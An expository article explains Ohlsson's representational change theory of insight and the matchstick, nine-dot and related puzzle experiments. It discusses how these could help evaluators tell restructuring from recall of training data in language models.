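# Using Ohlsson's theory of insight to tell restructuring from recall in language models

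## Insight problems and Ohlsson's explanation of them

Representational change theory is a psychological account of why people get stuck on problems they can solve and how they get unstuck. Stellan Ohlsson, a cognitive psychologist later based at the University of Illinois at Chicago, began developing it in 1984. In his view, past experience leads people to represent some unfamiliar problems in an unhelpful way, and they find the solution once that representation changes. The theory concerns human thinking, but it is also relevant to evaluating language models. When a model solves a problem that looks new, an evaluator wants to know whether it found a new way to represent the problem or reused something from its training.

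A language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Its developers train it on an enormous body of text, called the training corpus, by adjusting the network until it predicts the next piece well. Most developers then train it further on tasks with graded answers. Given a question, the network assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. This step, called sampling, is why the same question can get different answers on different tries. Many current models also write out their working, called the reasoning trace, before they answer.

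A language model's training corpus is too large for anyone to read through, so a puzzle that the evaluator believes is new may already be in it, along with its solution. Or the corpus may contain only a general trick that happens to fit the puzzle.

### The candle problem and the insight sequence

Insight problems are puzzles that most people understand at once but approach in the wrong way. Psychologists use them to study how people get past a misleading first view of a problem. The German Gestalt psychologist Karl Duncker published the best-known one in 1935. The participant gets a candle, a book of matches and a box of thumbtacks, and has to fix the candle to a wall and light it so that no wax drips on the table below. Some people try to pin the candle to the wall and others try to glue it with melted wax, but neither works. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand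 the candle in it.

People overlook the box as an object they could use because, when it is full of tacks, it looks like packaging. Psychologists call this functional fixedness. If the experimenter lays the tacks beside the box, nearly everyone finds the solution. In 1962, Sam Glucksberg found that more people solved the problem, and solved it faster, when the boxes were empty than when they were full. Offering a cash prize for speed made people with full boxes perform worse. Michael Frank and Michael Ramscar later gave people at Stanford University a written version, which 25% of them solved. When the researchers underlined the relevant objects in the text, the figure rose to 50%. Underlining adds no facts about boxes or tacks, so the people it helped must already have known enough to solve the problem.

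The candle problem illustrates the kind of difficulty Ohlsson set out to explain, but it is useless as a test of a language model because its solution has appeared in textbooks and on web pages for decades.

The Gestalt psychologists explained insight as restructuring, in which the solver stops seeing the parts of the situation in one arrangement and starts to see them in another. Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, recounts the dispute in which they proposed this. Behaviourists held that all thinking consists of associations learned from experience, so a person or animal in a truly unfamiliar situation can only act at random, like the cats that Edward Thorndike watched clawing their way out of boxes. The Gestalt psychologists pointed to people and animals that failed at first and then solved the problem without any trial and error. They concluded that the mind adds something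 to what experience supplies. Ohlsson calls their theory "as interesting as it was incomplete", because it left out how a bad structure turns into a better one. Wolfgang Köhler, one of the school's founders, looked for the answer in the self-organising properties of the cortex, which gave other psychologists little to test.

The school did leave a reliable description of how such solutions unfold. Hermann von Helmholtz and Henri Poincaré had noticed the pattern in scientific discovery, and Duncker and others reproduced it in the laboratory with small puzzles. Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues (1999), in *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving*, divide the process into exploration, impasse, insight and execution. The solver first tries the approaches that past experience suggests. When these fail, the solver reaches an impasse, which is both subjective (not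 knowing what to do next) and visible (no longer trying moves). If the solver keeps attending to the problem, a new idea sometimes comes to mind. A bad idea leaves the impasse in place, but after a good one the solver usually finishes quickly and without hesitation. *The irreconcilability of insight* notes a debate over whether every insight needs a preceding impasse, but Ohlsson built his theory around the cases that have one.

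### Why a competent solver gets stuck

Ohlsson found this sequence puzzling. Anyone who eventually solves a problem without help was competent to solve it all along, so why did they get stuck? And if something blocked them, how did they get past it without new information?

Zander, Öllinger and Volz (2016), in *Intuition and Insight*, describe a case from outside the laboratory. In August 1949, a wildfire threatened to trap a crew of smokejumpers in Mann Gulch, a canyon in Montana. One of them, Wagner Dodge, lit a second fire ahead of the group and stepped into the patch it had burnt bare, where the main fire would have no fuel. He survived. Dodge had long known that fire needs vegetation, but he had never heard of an escape fire. Escape fires are now standard practice, so a firefighter who lights one today is applying a lesson. An onlooker who knew nothing of either person's training could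 not tell the two acts apart. The evaluator of a language model is in much the same position.

To explain this puzzle, Ohlsson drew on the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who from the late 1950s described problem solving as search through a problem space. A problem space consists of the solver's mental representation of the problem, the goal, and the actions the solver will consider. The solver tries an action, often only in imagination, judges the result, and backs up if it looks bad. *Search and insight processes in card sorting games* (Öllinger, Szathmáry and Fedor, 2023) describes Ohlsson's representational change theory as an extension of this idea. Ohlsson asked what happens when the problem space a person has built contains no solution.

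Ohlsson's explanation has several steps, which the candle problem can illustrate. The solver first looks at the table and represents what is there as a candle, some matches and a box of tacks. This representation activates concepts, methods and rules about what is allowed in long-term memory. Tacks bring pinning to mind, and a candle brings soft wax. The active knowledge implicitly limits the options the solver will consider, here to pinning and gluing. Neither works, so after some failed attempts the solver reaches an impasse. Then the representation changes, and the solver sees the box as a separate object with a flat bottom and sides thin enough to take a tack. This change shifts activation across memory. Dormant knowledge, for instance that a flat object fixed to a wall can carry a load, becomes active and widens the set of options. The new set contains a solution only a few moves long,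 so the solver now finishes quickly.

The solver learns no new facts about the world in this story. The solver's knowledge about shelves was in memory from the start, but the first representation of the problem did not activate it.

Ohlsson's (1984) conference paper *Attentional Heuristics in Human Thinking* helps explain why people cannot simply run through everything they know until they find the useful item, although its subject is attention rather than impasses. People have poor access to their own know-how. They apply the grammar of their language without being able to state it, and engineers who build expert systems need a long time to extract the rules that an expert follows. People who do not know which mental operations are available cannot decide to carry out a particular one. On this argument, they can choose only what to attend to, and an operation starts when they attend to something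 suitable. A person who never attends to the box as an object therefore never applies their knowledge about shelves to it. Ohlsson expected the argument to be weaker in fields such as mathematics, where people can often name the operations they use.

### Three kinds of change, two kinds of impasse

Ohlsson's 1992 chapter, *Information-Processing Explanations of Insight and Related Phenomena*, sets out three ways a representation can change: elaboration, re-encoding and constraint relaxation. A later review, *Mechanism Models of the Conventional and Advanced Methods of Construction Safety Training*, describes these respectively as adding information, removing functional fixedness and reinterpreting rules.

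A riddle used by Öllinger and colleagues illustrates elaboration. One of three switches outside a house controls a bulb inside, and the solver must work out which. The solver may flip the switches freely, but not after opening the door. If the solver considers only whether the bulb is on or off, one look inside is not enough to distinguish three switches. The solver needs to add a property that the initial representation omitted, which is that a lit bulb gets warm. The solver turns one switch on for a few minutes, turns it off, turns on a second, and goes in. If the bulb is off but warm, the first switch controls it.

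In re-encoding, the solver classes an object as a different kind of thing, without adding anything. The tack box becomes a shelf. *The Mechanism of Restructuring in Geometry* (Ohlsson, 1990) uses the example of a hammer that the solver comes to see as a pendulum weight. The new class matters because it determines which actions seem applicable. A solver who sees the hammer as a weight, rather than as a tool for hitting things, may think to hang it from a string and let it swing.

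In constraint relaxation, the solver drops an assumption about what counts as an acceptable solution. Knoblich and colleagues illustrate this with a locked door. People normally assume that opening a door should not damage it, so they look for a key. In an emergency they may have to drop that assumption and look for an axe. The assumption comes from their experience with other doors, not from the problem itself.

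All three changes help only a solver who already has the knowledge that the new representation activates, so Ohlsson distinguished two kinds of impasse. In one, the solver lacks something the solution requires, and no change of representation will supply it. In the other, which he called an unwarranted impasse, the solver has the knowledge but it is inactive. For example, someone who grew up with LED lamps may be stuck on the switch riddle because they have never noticed that a bulb can get hot. They will behave the same way as someone who has burnt a finger on a bulb but hasn't thought of its heat while working on the riddle.

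Ohlsson's theory explains only unwarranted impasses, in which the thinker already has the knowledge needed to solve the problem. This limits its reach even among people. Nancy Nersessian and John Clement, who have studied how scientists reason, describe innovations in which the thinkers did not yet have the concepts they needed and had to build them through long cycles of modelling. A language model that fails a puzzle may likewise lack the relevant fact, in which case an evaluator cannot learn from the failure whether the model can restructure. Asking about the fact separately would often show whether the model knows it.

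### From the 1984 articles to the 2011 book

Ohlsson first presented the theory in two 1984 journal articles, both titled *Restructuring Revisited*. The first criticised the Gestalt account, and the second offered a replacement in the terms of Newell and Simon. Other researchers were attempting similar explanations. Simon had suggested in 1966 that sleeping on a problem helps because people forget their plan of attack sooner than they forget the problem, and can then form a better plan. Pat Langley and Randolph Jones proposed in 1988 that a stuck solver has failed to retrieve the right action, and gets unstuck when some outside event happens to bring it to mind. Ohlsson objected that both explanations require the solver to turn away from the problem, while people also have insights in the middle of working on one. In his own theory, restructuring is a change in how the solver represents the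 current state of the problem.

Ohlsson looked for such changes in a small study of geometry. Three psychology undergraduates learned some basic theorems and then thought aloud as they worked on proofs. One of them wanted to show that two angles were equal, and decided that he could do so if a certain triangle had two equal sides. He could not prove that the sides were equal, and got stuck. Later he returned to the same two lines and saw them as sides of two other triangles, which he had already proved congruent. The lines therefore had to be equal, and he soon completed the proof. He had parsed the lines into different figures, though the diagram was the same and he had learned no new theorem.

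Ohlsson found only ten such moments in about nine hours of recorded work, or roughly one an hour. In two of the three cases he analysed closely, the student restructured the diagram and still failed to find the proof. Three students are too few to estimate a rate for people in general, but the failures show that restructuring and solving are different events. An evaluator who counts only correct answers has therefore not measured restructuring.

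In the 1992 chapter, Ohlsson made past experience central to the theory as the source of the misleading first representation. The theory did not yet predict which problems would be hard. In a 1999 article, Ohlsson, Günther Knoblich, Hilde Haider and Detlef Rhenius tied a problem's difficulty to the scope of the constraint and the tightness of the chunk involved. They also added a second process to constraint relaxation, chunk decomposition, in which the solver breaks a familiar pattern into its parts. They stressed that neither process is deliberate and described both as responses to persistent failure.

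Ohlsson's 2011 book, *Deep Learning: How the Mind Overrides Experience*, proposes how failure could have that effect (the title does not refer to the neural-network method). He describes perception and memory as layers of units that compete for activation. Each failed attempt sends negative feedback down the layers and reduces the activation of the units that produced it. After enough failures, a previously weaker interpretation can overtake the dominant one, and the solver experiences the switch as a sudden idea. In the chapter on this mechanism, *Creative Insight*, Ohlsson adds that insights are brief events scattered through long stretches of ordinary analytical work. If he is right, an evaluator should expect a model's successful solution to consist mostly of routine steps even when it contains a restructuring.

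Thomas Ormerod and James MacGregor, who favour a rival theory based on search, doubt that repeated failure can do so much. In *The complementary roles of knowledge and strategy in insight problem-solving* (2020), they point out that the problem stays in front of the solver and presumably keeps reactivating the unhelpful knowledge. Something must also restore that knowledge afterwards, or people would leave a matchstick puzzle worse at arithmetic. They also ask how the right knowledge takes the place of the wrong knowledge, even if the wrong knowledge does fade. Negative feedback partly answers the first objection, because each new failure weakens the dominant interpretation again. It does little to answer the last, because the next strongest interpretation takes over whether or not it is useful. That would fit the geometry students who saw their diagrams afresh but made no progress. The theory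 therefore explains why solvers get stuck better than it explains how they find the answer.

Ohlsson considered whether his account might apply to machines. In an undated abstract, *How is it Possible to Create a New Idea?*, he lists the principles behind the account, including layered processing and negative feedback, and says that no special creative process starts at the moment of insight. He leaves open whether every creative system must follow these principles or whether they describe one type among many.

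## What the matchstick experiments predicted and found

In the 1999 article, Knoblich and colleagues set out to predict which matchstick arithmetic problems people would find hard. In each problem, matchsticks form a false equation in Roman numerals, and the solver must make it true by moving one stick. The solver may lift the stick to another place, turn it or slide it, but may not discard it. V and X always consist of two slanted sticks, and a slanted stick never counts as an I.

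Every puzzle in the study has only one solution, which takes a single move. Solvers don't have to keep track of a long plan, and the arithmetic is easy, so if one puzzle is harder than another, it is because the right move is harder to think of.

### Scope and tightness

People who meet a matchstick equation for the first time apply the rules of arithmetic to it. Knoblich and colleagues name three of these rules. Under the value constraint, a number stays as it is unless something else changes to compensate, as when one adds the same amount to both sides. Under the operator constraint, the same is true of the plus, minus and equals signs. The tautology constraint is the expectation that an equation sets out a calculation, so a statement like III = III = III looks pointless. These rules are useful at school, but every solution to a matchstick problem breaks at least one of them.

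The researchers propose that a constraint should be harder to drop if it has a wider scope, meaning that dropping it changes more of the problem representation. They compare a representation to a parse tree, the branching diagram linguists use to show how words form phrases and phrases form a sentence. In a matchstick equation, the numerals are at the bottom of the tree, terms such as III + I are above them, and the whole equation is at the top. The value constraint has a narrow scope because it applies to numerals. The operator constraint has a wider scope because it applies to terms, and the tautology constraint has the widest because it applies to the whole equation.

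The hypothesis is that the probability of relaxing a constraint is inversely proportional to its scope, because people make small repairs to a representation before large ones. But the researchers did not quantify scope, so in practice the hypothesis can only rank constraints by how likely people are to relax them.

The theory makes a similar prediction about chunks, which are familiar patterns that people perceive as units. People should break up loose chunks first, and tight ones only if they keep failing. A chunk is loose if its parts are meaningful patterns themselves. VII is loose, since anyone who reads it as seven can also see a V and two I's. V is tight because it splits only into two slanted lines that mean nothing in arithmetic. The plus and equals signs fall in between. A plus sign contains a minus sign and an upright stick that could pass for an I, but people rarely have a reason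 to look at it that way.

### Four types of problem

In a Type A problem, the solver only has to change numbers. For example, moving one I from the VII to the VI turns the false equation VI = VII + I into the true equation VII = VI + I. The move breaks the value constraint and takes apart only loose chunks.

A Type B problem also requires changing an operator. To solve I = II + II, the solver lifts the upright stick out of the plus sign, which leaves a minus sign, and adds it to the II beside the equals sign to make I = III − II. This move breaks both the value constraint and the operator constraint.

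In the Type C problem III = III + III, the solver turns the upright stick of the plus sign on its side to make a second equals sign, giving III = III = III. This move leaves the numbers unchanged but breaks the operator and tautology constraints.

Type D problems test the effect of tight chunks. To solve XI = III + III, the solver slides one stick in the X to form a V, which gives VI = III + III. As in Type A, the only constraint the solver has to relax is the value constraint, but the solver also has to see the X, a tight chunk, as two separate sticks.

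The theory therefore predicts that Type A is easier than Types B and D, and that Type B is easier than Type C. It doesn't predict how Type D compares with Types B and C, because it has no common scale for constraints and chunks. The steps from A to C also mix the two sources of difficulty, since a plus sign is a tighter chunk than VII, so only the comparison of A with D isolates one of them.

A second prediction, about transfer, is that once people have dropped a constraint or broken up a chunk, the change should last. Later problems of the same type should then be no harder for them than Type A, so they should improve most on the types that were hardest at first.

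### The first encounter and the second

For Experiment 1A, Knoblich and colleagues recruited 20 students at the University of Hamburg. The students first practised reading Roman numerals on a screen, so differences in reading speed would matter less. They then worked through two blocks of six problems, with five minutes for each. Each block contained all four types of problem. If a student ran out of time, the researchers told them the solution and moved on.

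The table gives median solution times in seconds for this experiment and the next two. The researchers recorded an unsolved problem as the full 300 seconds, so a median of 300 means at least half the participants failed to solve the problem.

| Type | 1A, first block | 1A, second block | 1B, only block | 2, first block | 2, second block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (VI = VII + I) | 40 | 33 | 43 | 61 | 45 |
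| B (I = II + II) | 155 | 38 | 126 | 95 | 48 |
| C (III = III + III) | 300 | 10 | 300 | 300 | 8 |
| D (XI = III + III) | 140 | 42 | 104 | 300 | 18 |

In the first block of Experiment 1A, both the solution times and the share of students who solved each type followed the predicted order. In the second block, students did no better on Type A but much better on Type C, and the differences between types were no longer statistically significant.

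The first experiment used only a few examples of each type, so the difficulty might have come from those particular equations. Experiment 1B tested this with new equations and 38 people in Munich, who solved a single block. The order of difficulty was the same. All the differences were statistically significant except the difference between the shares of people who solved Types A and B, which was in the predicted direction. The researchers attributed this exception to a ceiling effect, because five minutes was enough for most people to solve both types. Solution times, which have no such ceiling at the easy end, differed clearly.

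More than half the students in Experiment 1A failed the first Type C problem, and the experimenter then showed them the solution. The median time of 10 seconds on the next Type C problem covers both these students and those who had found the trick themselves. A fast second solution is therefore good evidence that a person now has a suitable representation, but it does not show whether they restructured the problem or were told the answer.

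### Transfer when the surface changes

Experiment 2 is the most relevant to evaluating language models because it separates how similar two problems look from whether they need the same change of representation. Edward Thorndike proposed in 1903 that practice on one task helps with another to the extent that the two share elements. On that view, the students in Experiment 1A improved because the second set of problems resembled the first.

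To test this, Knoblich and colleagues gave 78 students at the University of Illinois at Chicago the same six problems in the first block, then split them into four groups for the second. One of the first six was IV = V − III, a Type A problem whose solution is IV = VI − II. In the second block, one group saw this problem again, one saw the same numerals in a new order (V − III = IV), one saw new numerals in the old order (IX = X − III), and one saw new numerals in a new order (X − III = IX). All four groups had the same mix of problem types in the second block, so they all needed the same changes of representation.

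If similarity drives transfer, the group with identical problems should improve most, and the group with new numerals in a new order should improve least. (The article states this prediction in reverse, evidently by mistake.) If representational change drives transfer, all four groups should improve equally, by an amount that depends on the type of problem.

| What was new in the second block | Solved, first block | Solved, second block | Median seconds for Type C, second block |
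|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 96% | 6 |
| Order | 64% | 99% | 8 |
| Numerals | 64% | 95% | 8 |
| Order and numerals | 71% | 95% | 19 |

Overall, the share of problems solved rose from 66% to 96%, and similarity made almost no difference. The gain came from Types C and D. Students had already solved 96% of Type A and 90% of Type B problems in the first block, so they had little room to improve. The Chicago students read Roman numerals more slowly than the Hamburg students had, but the order of difficulty among the types was the same.

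Students solved nearly every problem in the second block, so similarity had little room to affect solution rates, and solution times are more informative. The times did not differ reliably between the groups for Types A and B. They did for Type C, where students took a median of 6 seconds when the problem was identical and 19 seconds when its numerals and order were both new. The differences for Type D fell just short of significance. Similarity therefore mattered a little, but the median for Type C had been 300 seconds in the first block, and most of that difficulty disappeared even for students whose second problem looked quite different.

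The researchers had not expected Types C and D to become easier than Type A, since their theory predicts that differences in difficulty level out, not that they reverse. They suggest after the fact that people may have learned to spot Type C problems at a glance, because each contains the same numeral three times. People may also have noticed that the two sides of every Type D problem differ by five.

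If this explanation is right, it weakens the main conclusion. A student who sees three equal numerals and repeats the move that worked last time is recalling a method in response to a cue. Experiment 2 cannot rule this out, because III = III + III and IV + IV = IV have different numerals in a different order but share the cue, as all Type C problems must. In *Relaxing learned constraints through cathodal tDCS on the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex*, Luft, Zioga and colleagues (2017) likewise observed that once their 60 participants had solved one Type C problem, they solved nearly all the later ones, and that the three equal numerals made the type easy to identify. An evaluator who borrowed the design would have to look for shared cues as well as shared wording.

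Experiment 2 also had no group that practised on other types of problem, so some of the gain could have come from general practice with matchsticks. Nasvytis and Fan made this kind of comparison in *Leveraging Speech to Identify Signatures of Insight and Transfer in Problem Solving*. They asked 189 people to think aloud while solving five matchstick problems. For some participants, all five problems needed the same kind of non-obvious solution, and for the others, each needed a different kind. The first group improved faster, so people carry over something specific to the kind of solution.

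In later experiments, practice on a series of insight problems made some new insight problems easier and others harder. Apparently, a representation that has just worked can itself cause fixation.

Knoblich and colleagues considered whether differences in recall could explain their results, since people might retrieve the procedure for picking up an object faster than the one for sliding or rotating it. They reply that people get plenty of practice at all of these in everyday life, so retrieving one should not take minutes longer than retrieving another. They add that few students in Germany or the United States solve matchstick puzzles as a pastime, so most participants were unlikely to have ready-made associations for them. The second argument cannot be used for a language model, because the puzzles and their solutions have been in print since 1999.

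### Removing one difficulty at a time

If Type C and Type D problems are hard for different reasons, it should be possible to remove one difficulty without removing the other. Experiment 3 tested this with 34 students in Hamburg and Munich, using puzzles that already had two equals signs. One was VI = III = III, a Type C problem in reverse. The solver turns one stick of the second equals sign upright to get VI = III + III. This should be easy, because the answer is an ordinary equation and breaks no rule of arithmetic. The Type D version was XI = VI = VI, which should stay hard because the solver still has to turn the X into a V.

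Both predictions held. All 16 students who began with the double-equals puzzles solved their Type C problem, in a median of 27 seconds. Of the 18 who began with ordinary equations, 61% solved theirs, and the median was 175 seconds. On Type D, 69% of the first group and 61% of the second succeeded, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the first group moved on to ordinary equations, they solved Type C in a median of 11 seconds, because they had already seen that an equation could have two equals signs and the constraint no longer slowed them down.

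This is the best evidence in the article that constraints and chunks are separate sources of difficulty, because the same manipulation had a large effect on one type and no clear effect on the other. But with groups of only 16 and 18, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on Type D. Unexpectedly, students took longer over Type A problems when these had two equals signs, with a median of 79 seconds against 32, although the difference was only marginally significant. The researchers suggest, again after the fact, that students first tried to turn the puzzle back into an ordinary equation.

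In four experiments, Knoblich and colleagues tested their hypotheses only as they apply to matchstick arithmetic. They acknowledge that they have no independent evidence that people store arithmetic knowledge as constraints.

Ormerod and MacGregor defend a rival to the representational change account, in which people get stuck because they search with poor rules of thumb, such as always choosing the move that seems to bring them closest to the goal. Öllinger, Jones and Knoblich (2006) tested the two explanations in *Heuristics and representational change in two-move matchstick arithmetic tasks*. They gave 120 people puzzles that needed two moves, one to a numeral and one to an operator. In some puzzles the numeral move brought the two sides of the equation closer in value, and in others it pushed them further apart. A solver who always tries to close the gap should struggle with the puzzles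 where it first has to grow. But whether the gap shrank or grew had minimal effect on solution rates, while the amount of representational change a puzzle required had a strong effect.

Luft and colleagues tried to loosen the constraints directly. They passed a weak electric current through the scalp over a part of the left frontal cortex that helps people apply learned rules, in the direction expected to dampen its activity. Only four of the 60 participants had solved a Type C problem beforehand, and the researchers excluded them from the comparison. After the stimulation, six of the 19 people (32%) who had received the dampening current solved a Type C problem, compared with 5% of those who had received current in the opposite direction and 5% of those who had received a sham treatment. The groups did not differ significantly in how many people solved the other types. The finding fits the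 theory well, but the groups were small, and one or two more solvers in the other groups would have weakened the result.

The same participants reported a feeling of insight for 54% of their first successes on Type A problems and 63% on Type C. Solvers' reports of insight are therefore a poor guide to how much restructuring a problem required.

### Where solvers look

Solution times show that something delays people, but not what they do during the delay. In 2001, Knoblich, Ohlsson and the psychologist Gary Raney recorded the eye movements of 24 students in Chicago. Each student worked on one problem each of Types A, C and D while biting on a bar to keep their head still. Twenty-three students solved the Type A problem, 18 the Type D problem and nine the Type C problem.

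The first of the researchers' three predictions was that people at an impasse would stare, because they had stopped trying moves. People's gaze did rest longer on each spot in the two hard problems than in the easy one, and these pauses grew longer over time. But the increase did not differ reliably between the hard problems and the easy one, although the theory predicts impasses only on the hard ones.

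The second prediction was that people would first look at the numbers and neglect the operators, because they had learned from arithmetic that numbers are the part to change. Their longer pauses showed this pattern on all three problems.

Finally, the theory predicts that successful solvers will shift their gaze to the part of the equation they had neglected. In the last third of their working time, people who solved Type C looked much more at the plus and equals signs, and those who solved Type D looked more at the numeral containing the X. People who failed showed no such shift. This result is more specific support for the theory than solution times can provide, because a theory that only explains why people get stuck does not predict where they will look when they get unstuck. However, it is based on nine people who solved Type C and only six who failed Type D.

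The study also left open whether the shift is sudden. Bilalić, Graf and colleagues (2019), in *The temporal dynamics of insight problem solving*, note that the last third of a long attempt is long enough for a gradual change. They repeated the experiment with the Type C problem VI = VI + VI and 61 students in Austria, after excluding two who already knew the solution, and divided each attempt into ten equal parts instead of three. On average, people who solved the problem were already looking more at the plus sign by about 60% of the way through.

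A group's average can rise smoothly even if each person shifts abruptly, because people shift at different moments. Bilalić and colleagues therefore had independent raters judge the pattern of each of the 26 successful solvers separately. The raters classed 54% of the patterns as gradual and 27% as sudden, and could not classify the rest. Solvers who turned to the plus sign early also felt that the solution had come less suddenly. These results suggest that restructuring can be abrupt, but perhaps usually is not.

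Students who had not solved the problem after five minutes were given the hint "You can change the operators, too". The hint made clear which constraint to drop, and they looked at the operators more, but only two people found the solution in the next 20 seconds. The others still had to work out what to do with the operators, and those who never succeeded eventually went back to looking at the numbers. The slow response is also evidence against the idea that people had thought of VI = VI = VI early on but were reluctant to propose something so odd.

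Analysis of variance, the standard test in these studies, fits a straight or smoothly curved trend, so it can easily miss an abrupt change and tends to place its start too early. In *Tracing Cognitive Processes in Insight Problem Solving*, Graf, Danek and colleagues (2023) instead used change-point analysis, which estimates when a series of measurements departs from its earlier course. It placed the solvers' shift to the plus sign at about 90% of their working time, while a curved trend would have placed the start of the rise at about 80%. Graf and colleagues presented these data because the jump was sudden, so their result shows that the method can locate a jump but is little evidence of how common jumps are.

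In the same data, people who solved the problem only after a hint turned to the plus sign gradually. About a third of the way through their remaining time, they first looked more at the equals sign, and from the halfway point they concentrated increasingly on the plus sign. We would expect this pattern from people who have already dropped the constraint and are trying the moves the new representation allows.

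## How retrieval, search and restructuring differ

Under Ohlsson's theory, a model can both restructure a problem and draw on its training to solve it, because a new representation helps by activating knowledge that was already in memory. Retrieval therefore follows every successful restructuring, so evidence that a model used stored knowledge is not evidence that it failed to restructure.

A more useful question is where the new representation came from. The solver may have remembered it, taken it from a hint or worked it out from failed attempts. Ormerod and Ross similarly sort theories of creative thinking by whether they trace new ideas to prior knowledge, the pursuit of a goal or the surroundings. The representation may also have stayed the same, because it already contained the solution and the solver only had to search for it.

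### Four routes through the nine-dot problem

The nine-dot problem, which dates from 1930, shows how these possibilities differ. The solver has to connect nine dots, arranged in a three-by-three square, with four straight lines, without lifting the pen or retracing a line. Kershaw and Ohlsson report in *Training for Insight* that fewer than 5% of college students solve it in a few minutes.

In one solution, the first line runs from the top left dot along the top row to where a fourth dot would be. The second runs diagonally down to the left, through the middle dot of the right column and the middle dot of the bottom row, and stops below the left column. The third goes up the left column to the top left dot, and the fourth goes diagonally from there to the bottom right dot. Two of the three turns are outside the square.

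The easiest way to produce this drawing is to copy it from memory. Someone who has seen the finished figure, which looks like an arrow, can do this without knowing why it works. *The Remnants of Insight* (Ormerod, Fioratou and colleagues, 2006) describes this kind of recall with another puzzle. The solver has to join four pieces of chain into a closed necklace for at most 15 cents, when opening a link costs 2 cents and closing one costs 3. The solution is to take one piece apart completely and use its links to join the others. Only three of 44 people found it, and the researchers then showed it to everyone. All 44 could later solve the same puzzle within two minutes. But only 11 solved a version with pieces of different lengths, although the researchers had told them that the first puzzle might help. Eight of the others broke three links off one of the longer pieces, repeating steps from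 the old solution that did not fit the new puzzle.

Other people remember only the advice to go outside the square. This changes how they represent the problem, because they now consider drawing on the blank paper outside it, but they still have to work out the lines. Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba (1981) found that telling people they could leave the square helped only in combination with hints that gave away part of the solution, such as the first line. Chronicle, Ormerod and MacGregor (2001) gave visual hints, but people still almost never solved the basic problem.

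Remembering the advice to draw outside the square is not much better. Ormerod and colleagues analysed the attempts of 33 people who had seen the nine-dot problem before and were given ten 30-second tries. Seventeen solved it within two tries, but 11 never did. Most of the 16 who had not solved it within two tries drew lines outside the square, and eight of them alternated between going outside and staying inside. They remembered the advice but could not quickly turn it into a solution.

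A solver can also try one set of lines after another until one works. This fails if the solver considers only lines that start and end on a dot, because no set of four such lines will work. A solver who considers turning at any point on the paper has no boundary to drop and can find the answer by trial and error. Wareham (2017), in *The Roles of Internal Representation and Processing in Problem Solving Involving Insight*, quotes the conclusion of Öllinger, Jones and Knoblich (2014) that no class of problems requires everyone to change their representation, because a solver whose first representation is adequate needs only good rules of thumb. A puzzle that forces most people to restructure may therefore be an ordinary search problem for a language model.

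The remaining route is restructuring, which Ohlsson's theory describes. The solver begins with lines inside the square, fails, and then starts making turns where there is no dot, without a hint or any memory of the trick. Few people do this. The experiments that supplied the 33 people above also included nearly 200 others who were new to the problem, and none of them solved it in ten tries.

### Telling the routes apart

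A solver could have reached a correct drawing by any of the four routes. To tell which one it used, an evaluator needs to see its earlier attempts and how it handles altered versions of the puzzle.

Altered versions of the nine-dot problem help to distinguish memory of the solution drawing from memory of the advice to go outside the square. Someone who remembers only the drawing should solve the original at once but have trouble when the dots move. Someone who remembers the advice should go outside the square in both versions and make mistakes in both.

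Remembered advice is much harder to distinguish from an unprompted discovery. Once both solvers know they can draw outside the square, they have the same lines left to find and are likely to make the same mistakes. An attempt that starts inside the square and ends outside is weak evidence of discovery, because people who have been shown the solution may also start inside. When Weisberg and Alba retested 23 people a week after showing them the solution, seven stayed inside the square on their first attempt. Psychologists can ask participants whether they have seen the puzzle before, but an evaluator cannot rely on a model's answer to that question and has to check for recall in other ways.

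To distinguish search from restructuring, the evaluator has to look at the whole series of attempts. If lines outside the square appear among the others from the beginning, the solver was probably searching a space that included them. If they are absent for a long time and then become common, the space has probably changed. A single line outside the square is not enough to show this change. Kershaw, Ohlsson and Coyne, in *The Fallacy of Single-Source Explanations*, found that five of 30 untrained people drew outside the square, although hardly anyone solves the problem without training. The evaluator may also not see every attempt, because a person can try lines mentally and a model can consider options that never appear in its reasoning trace.

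### Progress monitoring

This section has so far treated search as an alternative to restructuring. In 2001, James MacGregor, Thomas Ormerod and Edward Chronicle argued that search also explains why people get stuck on the nine-dot problem and why a few eventually look outside the square. Their progress-monitoring theory does not assume that people start with the mistaken belief that their lines must stay inside the square.

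In this theory, people choose the line that crosses out the most dots, which is a form of hill-climbing (always taking the step that seems to bring the goal closest). They then check whether the line makes satisfactory progress by comparing the number of dots it crosses out with the number of dots left divided by the number of lines left.

With nine dots and four lines, the first line has to cross out at least 2.25 dots. A line along the top row crosses out three, so it passes. That leaves six dots for three lines, and a line down the right side crosses out the required two. Four dots and two lines remain, and a line along the bottom row also crosses out two. The centre dot and the middle dot of the left column are left, and one line from the bottom left corner cannot reach both. The solver made good progress with each of the first three lines, and learns that the approach is wrong only when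 there are no lines left.

People who plan several lines ahead (the theory calls this lookahead) should notice the problem sooner. MacGregor and colleagues estimated that about a third of people look one line ahead, a third look two ahead and a third look three ahead. When no available line meets the criterion, people become more likely to consider new kinds of lines, including ones that leave the square.

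MacGregor and colleagues tested the theory by drawing the first line of a solution for people. Some received the horizontal line along the top row, which runs on past the square, and others received the diagonal from corner to corner, which stays inside. If an assumed boundary is the main obstacle, the horizontal line should help more, because it shows that leaving the square is allowed and already reaches one of the two turning points on blank paper. But people should fail the criterion sooner after the diagonal, because the next two lines inside the square can cross out only three dots, compared with four after the horizontal line. The diagonal did help more, which an assumed boundary cannot explain. Ormerod and colleagues report that 47% of people solved the problem with the diagonal and 28% with the horizontal line in one experiment, and 65% and 43% in another.

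The theory is less successful at explaining where the new lines come from. Öllinger, Fedor and colleagues (2016) point out in *Insight into the ten-penny problem* that rules of thumb can show people that their current options are inadequate without showing them how to find others. Ormerod, MacGregor and colleagues (2022) answer in *Conceptual recoding of new ideas during and after solution of an insight problem* that people find new options in their own failed attempts. For example, someone who compares two failed drawings may notice that the lines differ in length and angle, and then try other lengths and angles.

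To test this, they gave 136 people either the usual problem or a version that allows only three lines. The three-line version can be solved with long, slightly tilted lines that meet far outside the square. People working on it should fail the criterion after their first line and so start looking for new ideas earlier, even though it sounds harder. 35% solved it, compared with 13% for the usual version. People who had worked on the three-line version first then did much better on the usual one, with 42% solving it. However, everyone had seen the answer to the first puzzle before starting the second, so some of this gain could come from remembering a drawing with lines outside the square.

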